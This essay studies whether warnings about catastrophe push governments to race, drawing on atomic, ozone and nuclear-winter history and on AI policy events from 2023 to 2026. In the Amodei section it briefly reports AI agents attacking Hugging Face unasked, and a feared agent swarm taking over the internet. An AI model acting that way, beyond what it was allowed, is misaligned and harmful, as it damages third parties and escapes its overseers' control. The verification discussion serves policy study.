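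President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no veto in the Security Council on atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin with disarmament, with countries banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. The veto would remain, and each country's own laws would set the penalties.

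In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which other countries took as an effective veto. In 1948 the General Assembly approved a version of the plan by 40 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union opposed, according to a chronology in an archive hosted by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

A government considering this remedy had reason to doubt all four beliefs that make an agreement credible. Denaturing did not work, so the agreement might not have removed the danger. Secretary of State James Byrnes had already offended senators by excluding them from atomic diplomacy, so American ratification was uncertain. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union trusted the other to comply, and Joseph Stalin opposed the foreign inspectors who might have caught cheating in time.

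### Boyer's account of how fear worked out

Critics warned at the time that frightening people would do harm. The historian Lewis Mumford thought that the louder the scientists shouted, the less the public heard them, and Lilienthal complained in 1947 that people too scared to think would make no progress. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. A year later Eugene Rabinowitch, who had been prominent in the campaign, concluded that it had encouraged the reliance on atomic weapons that it was meant to prevent. He wrote that Americans were "half-educated" because they had learned how terrifying the bomb was but not that diplomacy offered the best escape.

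Boyer agrees with him. In an essay first published in 1986, he writes that most Americans came to believe that having more and bigger nuclear weapons than anyone else would keep them safe. He concludes that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War were rooted in the terror that the scientists had cultivated. His argument closely resembles the claim about AGI, except that the frightened audience is the public rather than the government.

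Polls give his account only limited support. In September 1945, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Before the scientists' campaign began, therefore, most people already accepted one of its main points but still opposed sharing the secret.

Poll results also depended on how the question was worded. In October 1945 only 17 per cent wanted the Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, which Melillo takes as evidence that the public was unconvinced. But Zaidi and Dafoe cite a poll from the same month in which 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. This would have required the United States to give up much less than international control, because it could have kept its bombs.

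By 1947 a majority of Americans thought that atomic bombs made war less likely, but a majority was also willing to start an atomic war. Faith in the bomb as a deterrent fits Boyer's view that Americans looked to weapons for safety, but it does not show that fear made them do so. In a 1948 Gallup poll that he cites, 61 per cent of college-educated Americans expected atomic energy to do more good than harm in the long run. None of these polls measured answers to the same question before and after the campaign, so they cannot show how much it changed people's minds.

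The scientists' movement also lost influence for reasons unrelated to fear of the bomb. According to Drueding, scientists lost their security clearances because of accusations of disloyalty, and financial and political troubles had essentially shut the movement down by 1950. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* adds that scientists turned from public campaigning to private negotiation. The remedy lost many of its best-known advocates just as the Soviet test made the danger more urgent.

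### Other explanations for the arms race

The scientists' campaign did little to cause the Soviet side of the arms race. The Soviet Union had a bomb project during the war and sped it up after Hiroshima. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe Stalin was fully committed to a bomb from August 1945, two months before the scientists went public in America. They also think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

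The American half does not fit the timing either, because the arsenal grew slowly while the campaign was at its height. In January 1946 American war planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs. The country had about seven at the end of that year and still fewer than 20 in 1947. The number passed 100 in 1949 and 10,000 by 1959. Boyer could reply that the campaign shaped attitudes that mattered only later, when the public supported the hydrogen bomb. But by then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, which would have alarmed Americans even if the scientists had kept quiet.

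Many of the leaders who built the weapons were also less frightened than the public. Most American policymakers were confident of staying ahead, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb or an arms race much either. Zaidi and Dafoe list far greater concern about an arms race among the few changes that might have made international control possible.

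Truman is harder to classify because his horror of the bomb seems to have made him reluctant to use it but did not stop him from building more. In a July 1945 diary entry quoted by Boyer, he wondered whether the bomb was the "fire destruction" prophesied in the Bible. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he rejected a proposal for a pre-emptive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

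Inspection was a more serious obstacle than fear. The United States wanted enough access to be sure the Soviet Union was not secretly arming, and the Soviet Union considered such access a threat to its survival. The first step of Baruch's plan made this worse. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

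The dispute over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the United Nations would probably break down, and the other members could then act as they liked, including by going to war. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union was growing before the scientists began their campaign. From early 1945 the two governments disagreed over Poland, Romania and Germany. In February 1946 news of Soviet atomic spies caused a sharp drop in American support for international control. The drop came from public fear that a rival might steal the bomb, rather than fear of the bomb itself.

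The best evidence that warnings without a credible remedy lead states to race comes from what officials said about the hydrogen bomb. In September 1949, Truman responded to the Soviet atomic test by calling again for enforceable international control (Truman Library, 1949). Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, later urged him to build the hydrogen bomb in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive). Strauss argued that, until disarmament was universal, America needed the most potent weapons that technology could devise. He also doubted that Soviet leaders would believe an American promise not to build the bomb. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said that work on all atomic weapons would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved".

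Truman and Strauss both gave the lack of an agreement as a reason to build. But Truman had taken a similar position on the day of the Nagasaki bombing. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he said that America and Britain would keep the secret until there were means to control the bomb, so the scientists' campaign cannot have given him that idea. A government can also easily blame a missing treaty, especially one it no longer expects to get. If Truman and Strauss meant what they said, they were choosing a national remedy for a danger they acknowledged, which is danger control rather than a defence against fear.

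Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control failed for more than enough reasons, and that better policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome. The scientists' campaign may have made Americans more willing to accept the hydrogen bomb, but an arms race would probably have happened even without it.

### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. The danger came from consumer products, and making more CFCs gave no country a military advantage.

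Governments acted first where a remedy was easy. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where manufacturers could use other propellants or pumps instead. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, and progress slowed for several years. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s because it saw no market for them. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

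In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. At the time, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out.

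The substitutes were therefore credible when countries signed the treaty, but they were not yet on sale for most uses. The prospect of regulation encouraged companies to develop them, which in turn lowered the expected cost of regulation. A warning about AGI might likewise help create a remedy, for example by encouraging governments to fund ways of monitoring data centres.

For most of the twelve years between the first warning and DuPont's announcement about substitutes, governments took partial measures, delayed and argued about the science. They did not race, because they had nothing to gain by being first. This fits the extended parallel process model better than it fits the claim that warnings about AGI without a credible remedy lead states to race. A missing remedy can lead to delay when a country cannot protect itself by acting first.

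The treaty was also unusually attractive. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later paid poorer countries to comply. Rivals considering a treaty on AGI would have much more to lose if the others cheated.

### Nuclear winter and arms control

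In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues announced that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and freeze much of the land for months. A country that launched a successful first strike might destroy itself even if its enemy never fired back. Of the four warnings, this one most resembles the warning that AGI could turn on whoever builds it. The superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, and Sagan proposed cutting their arsenals to a level that could not cause such a freeze, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

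The warning produced no quick agreement. Three weeks later Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe because new American missiles had begun arriving there. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but presented it as another reason for its existing policies, including research on missile defence. President Ronald Reagan had announced that research in March 1983, before Sagan's warning, when the public was already afraid of nuclear war. Boyer believes the announcement undercut the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Reagan had offered frightened people a national remedy that did not depend on Soviet promises.

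Arms control recovered after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Gorbachev later said that models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. His account deserves some weight because he made the decisions, but he gave it years later and had good reason to present himself as responding to science.

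Gorbachev had reasons to cut weapons besides nuclear winter. The Soviet economy was struggling, Reagan disliked nuclear weapons, and the accident at Chernobyl in 1986 had shown how far radioactive contamination could spread. That same year, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated that the cooling after a nuclear war would be much milder than Sagan's team had suggested. If fear of nuclear winter had been the main force behind the arms talks, this finding should have slowed them, but they sped up.

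Gorbachev made the remedy more credible by accepting inspectors, but he eased the rivalry at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case alone which change mattered more.

### What the four cases can show

| | Einstein-Szilard letter | Atomic scientists | Ozone | Nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | A German bomb | Atomic war, with no defence | Skin cancer and other harm from ultraviolet light | Extreme cold after a nuclear war, even for the attacker |
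| **Named a rival?** | Yes | No: the danger was any country with a bomb | No | No |
| **Remedy offered** | A national programme | International control | Fewer CFCs | Much smaller arsenals |
| **Credibility of the remedy** | Uncertain until 1941 | Low | High for spray cans, rising for other uses from 1986 | Low until Gorbachev accepted inspectors |
| **What governments did** | Little at first, then a crash programme | Negotiated while building bombs | Partial bans and delay, then a treaty | Little at first, then a treaty |
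| **Other explanations** | The war with Germany | Soviet work under way, disputes over inspection, earlier distrust | Low costs and no military advantage | Gorbachev's other aims and a weaker rivalry |

These cases can help trace how warnings affect what states do. Letters, diaries and the order of events show what leaders knew, what they feared and which remedies they considered. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying such evidence instead of relying on the outcome, because the early atomic period is a single case and one large shock could have changed how it turned out.

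But these cases don't let us separate the effect of a weak remedy from the effect of a strong rivalry. International control of the bomb lacked credibility, and the two countries that needed to agree on it were bitter rivals. The ozone treaty offered a credible remedy, and there was no military rivalry to overcome. In the 1980s the remedy improved as the rivalry eased. Rivalry can also weaken a remedy directly, since a government that expects its rival to attack will not trust that rival to keep a treaty. The lack of a remedy might then be only a result of the hostility that causes the race. Four famous cases, not chosen at random, are also weak evidence of how often governments race after being warned.

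Applying these cases to AI raises further doubts. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear tests are easier to detect from abroad than AI development, and that private companies now lead the work on AI. People in 1945 had seen what the bomb did to two cities, while governments might have to decide about AGI before it has caused comparable harm. These differences make a joint remedy harder to find or believe in. But Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1945 and that their interests conflicted less.

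The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a more informative case because it comes close to combining a strong rivalry with a credible remedy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and each could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere without sending inspectors. Boyer, who blames fear for the earlier arms race, thinks that public fear of radioactive fallout played a crucial role in bringing about the treaty. A remedy that did not depend on trust may therefore have helped turn fear into restraint even between bitter rivals. But the restraint was limited, because both countries continued to test underground and build more weapons.

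## Case reports: AI warnings and what governments did, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, scientists and company heads have repeatedly warned governments that AI could cause a catastrophe. If warnings without a credible remedy lead states to race, a government that heard these warnings and saw no way to restrain its rivals should have sped up its own AI development afterwards. As in the historical cases, it also matters what remedy came with each warning, whether the warning named a rival, and what the government was already doing.

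### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement named no rival and proposed no remedy, so it is close to a pure case of a warning without a remedy. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had proposed a verifiable six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but gave no method of verifying the pause.

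Governments mostly responded with cautious cooperation. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to study the risks together but set no limits on development. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and President Joe Biden ordered companies that trained the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

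The United States also practised self-help, tightening its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China two weeks before the summit. But it had introduced the main controls in October 2022, before the extinction statement and the release of ChatGPT. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials adopted them partly because they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Some of those involved knew the arguments about catastrophe well. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Earlier, less public warnings may therefore have influenced the controls, though the belief that AGI would bring dominance is about its power rather than its danger to whoever builds it.

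### Proposals to win in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The danger was that China would get there first. Like Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter, the recommendation offered a national remedy for a rival's weapon. It shows that an official body wanted to race, but not that fear of losing control of AGI was the reason.

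Other parts of the American government were cooperating with China at the time. Three days before the commission published its report, Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats the speech as typical of the period. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposes to remove regulations, build data centres faster, discourage states from making their own AI rules, and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. It also recommends research on how to understand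 and control AI systems.

The plan was self-help, and much of it was racing. But its main goal was to get the world to adopt American technology, not to reach AGI first. It also did not follow a new warning about AGI that could explain it.

### September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and issued a viral warning that AI could end the world if it grew out of control. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the White House AI adviser David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley accused Coxon of coordinating with non-profits that Republicans consider hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own. The accusation could be a defensive reaction to fear, but discrediting a critic is also an ordinary political tactic that people use when they are not afraid.

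On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

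1. **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company would give outside inspectors the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
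3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

With this warning, Amodei proposed a remedy, a slowdown in AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a coordinated slowdown.

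Trump refused the next day. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he blamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen", and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". The first remark is denial and the second is self-help. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help address the risks. This comes closest to the claim's reasoning because it treats being first as the remedy, but Trump did not expect the catastrophe to happen, so he was not racing to escape it.

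The proposal also met suspicion in China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times as calling it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei supports chip controls, which made that interpretation easy to reach.

On 23 September Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman called for countries to share incident reports quickly. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to other countries.

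On 24 September, a day after telling the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week, and the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

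The two governments then announced their dialogue on AI and the channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China promised one "in November 2026".

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). It doesn't depend on any other country, so it is closer to self-help than to cooperation, but it does not speed up AI development.

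### What followed, up to December 2026

The administration took several steps to stay ahead. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

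Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. Bessent announced their agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it.

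*Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump now spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. He was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. He told CNBC that America must stay ahead, and that its own frontier laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

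The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes consultant George Chen, who thought both sides might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The domestic accord also gained deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the White House statement, and iDNES.cz reports similar deadlines. Stricter rules may follow, because Democrats take control of Congress in 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)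 predicts that they will find some Republican support but face resistance from Trump.

| Episode | Danger asserted | Rival named | Remedy offered | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction statement, 2023** | Human extinction | None | None | Mostly cooperation, with tighter chip controls |
| **Bletchley summit, 2023** | Catastrophic harm | None | Joint study of the risks | Cooperation |
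| **Commission report, 2024** | China reaching AGI first | China | A national AGI programme | A recommendation of self-help |
| **AI Action Plan, 2025** | Losing the lead in AI | China | Fewer rules and faster building | Self-help |
| **Amodei's essay, September 2026** | Losing control of AI | China | Evaluators, then a coordinated slowdown | Denial and self-help from Trump |
| **Security Council briefing, September 2026** | A threat to global security | None | Incident reports and mutual verification | Denial in public, limited cooperation in private |
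| **Shenzhen summit, November 2026** | Military AI acting without humans | None | Human involvement in military decisions | Cooperation, alongside new chip controls |

### Whether anyone could check a rival's compliance

The last of the four beliefs a state needs before it will trust a treaty is that it would see cheating in time to respond. The remedies on offer did little to support that belief. The Bletchley declaration set no verifiable limits, and the domestic accord covers only American companies. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement will work in practice, and a foreign observer would struggle to tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target.

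The incident channel requires less trust. A government could hide its own accidents, but the victims might reveal them, and a country that reported honestly would lose little if its rival did not report honestly. For the same reason, the channel would do little to stop either country from racing.

Researchers have proposed more ambitious ways to check limits on the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the part of the model they are working on, and that developers keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, match each saved copy to a recorded run, and repeat parts of that run to check whether the record was accurate.

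Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips and recognise any forbidden copy they find, they have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of detecting the run. They would have no chance of finding undeclared chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory. This may become harder as China makes more of its own. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own supply and so was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy.

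Mauricio Baker and colleagues were cautiously hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, using security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. However, much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs testing against determined cheats. A government would therefore have had good reason in 2026 to doubt that it could verify a pause, though that might not be true for long.

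Chip monitoring would also miss some of what Amodei wants to limit. To check how far AI is building its own successors, inspectors would have to follow a company's research closely. Embedded evaluators could do this in an American laboratory under American law. Under a treaty, each country would have to admit inspectors whom the other trusted, and those inspectors might learn valuable secrets. A similar fear of foreign access helped defeat the Baruch plan.

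Washington accepted only remedies that required little trust in China and hardly any loss of speed. This is consistent with the idea that doubts about a rival's compliance block a joint slowdown, but also with the possibility that the government simply did not want to slow down.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

Companies have promoted the race with China for commercial reasons. According to Transformer, American fears of losing the race date to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the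 country behind its Chinese competitors.

Military contractors used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. After Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War".

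Other companies have used China to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its submission to the government on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support each of its proposals. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

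Transformer has a possible conflict of interest because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supports work on catastrophic risks from AI. But the article also reports that organisations funded by Open Philanthropy helped spread the idea of a race to AGI among Biden's officials. Its evidence shows that companies repeated the message and often benefited from it. It does not show how much the message changed policy, since some officials would have worried about China anyway.

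These campaigns may also help explain why talk of a race persuades governments more than talk of extinction does. Wang's advertisement described a danger, named a rival, and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Washington could carry out the plan alone, which made it a remedy high in self-efficacy, in the terms of fear-appeal research. The extinction statement contained only a threat. An official who had read both might well choose the plan, even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

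Some officials support a race while doubting that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American technology. Fear of AGI cannot explain why these officials want to win, but market share and military strength can. AP reports that Trump also values AI as a driver of the stock market. Protection motivation theory allows for such rewards.

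### Whether China is racing

The Chinese government has heard many of the same warnings and signed the Bletchley declaration, but its published plans put adoption first. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across the economy, partly to offset an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

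If a warning without a treaty were enough to cause a race to AGI, China should show more signs of one. But China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so its leaders may have decided they could not win. That would fit the suggestion that states respond to warnings by racing only if they believe they can win. China's plans could also be misleading, since a government would have good reason to keep an AGI programme secret. And several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, openly want to build AGI, though they spend far less on it than their American competitors.

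People who favour a race can therefore reply that the rivalry is real even if companies exaggerate it. China could benefit from an American pause even without a government AGI programme, because its companies could catch up and its army could use what they built. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the model of two rival states, that outcome is the loss a state suffers when only the other side races.

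How much a country would lose by holding back depends on the size of its lead. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that speed does not produce a lasting lead, so it is foolish to give up safety rules for speed. But with a gap that small, a country that paused could soon fall behind. By September 2026, Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western leadership. Trump also says that America is leading "by a lot". If he is right, a short slowdown would be less risky than he suggests.

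Talk of a race can also make restraint harder for the other side. At a Shanghai conference in summer 2025, just after the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant complained that its opening line undermined people in China arguing for safety rules. If the Chinese government then speeds up, American officials will have better evidence of the race they already believed in.

### What the order of events can show

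Some events happened in the order that the claim predicts. Warnings about AGI grew louder in 2023, and American policy increasingly aimed to stop China from reaching AGI first. In September 2026 prominent developers warned of losing control, and within ten weeks the administration announced a new military command, a force to preserve America's lead, and tighter chip controls. The administration never had a tested way to verify that China was slowing down.

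But each of those three measures has another likely cause. Hegseth announced the new command only 18 days after Amodei's essay, so planning probably began before the essay appeared. Trump said the purpose of the Super Intelligence Force was to keep America in the lead, which was already his policy in 2025. The chip controls followed a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy.

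Earlier events fit less well with the claim that warnings lead states to race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the administration submitted the 2024 request in March 2023, before the extinction statement. The 2022 chip controls also came before the statement. The race was already under way, though warnings may have strengthened it.

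The same warnings also produced opposite responses within one government. After Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She had no more assurance than Trump that China would comply. The lack of a treaty therefore did not determine how American politicians reacted, although Ansari, unlike Trump, does not have to decide how the country responds to China.

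Causation is especially hard to show because no government has yet heard a warning about AGI that came with a proven way to check whether a rival is complying, so nobody can compare how governments respond with and without a credible remedy. Nor can anyone observe what the United States would have done without the warnings. The record can rule out some simple explanations, such as the claim that the extinction statement started the race, but it cannot show how much slower the race would have been if a treaty had been ready.

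### Developers who warned and then built

The companies provide clearer examples of people who feared AI and built it. According to Transformer, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Their company now competes with OpenAI at the frontier. Amodei writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that a careful company could reduce the risk for everyone. This is self-help by a developer, because it relies on the company's own strength and good conduct rather than on an agreement that all companies stop.

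Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. As evidence that the strategy works, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

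The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this trade in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, they don't justify the extra speed. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei could reply that it would have less influence there, but neither of them measures how much influence a lead gives or how much it speeds up the field.

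In Witte's terms, Amodei's account describes danger control. He accepts the danger and believes he has a remedy, since he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He may instead be bolstering a choice he had already made. He says he formed his view before founding Anthropic, which would count against bolstering, but he wrote that account years later and has a company to defend. Profit is also a plausible motive. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock-market listing when he called for the slowdown.

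Amodei also changed his view on a pause in 2026. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers to come, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He attributes the change to the evidence of danger and the use he now sees for the time. His greater sense of danger made him want to go more slowly, not faster, and he called for a slowdown before any verified agreement with China existed.

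Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. This weakens the argument that competition prevents a developer from slowing down. But American companies share a government that could make them slow down together and punish any that cheated. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so even if competing companies learned to restrain each other, the two governments would still need a different way to restrain each other.
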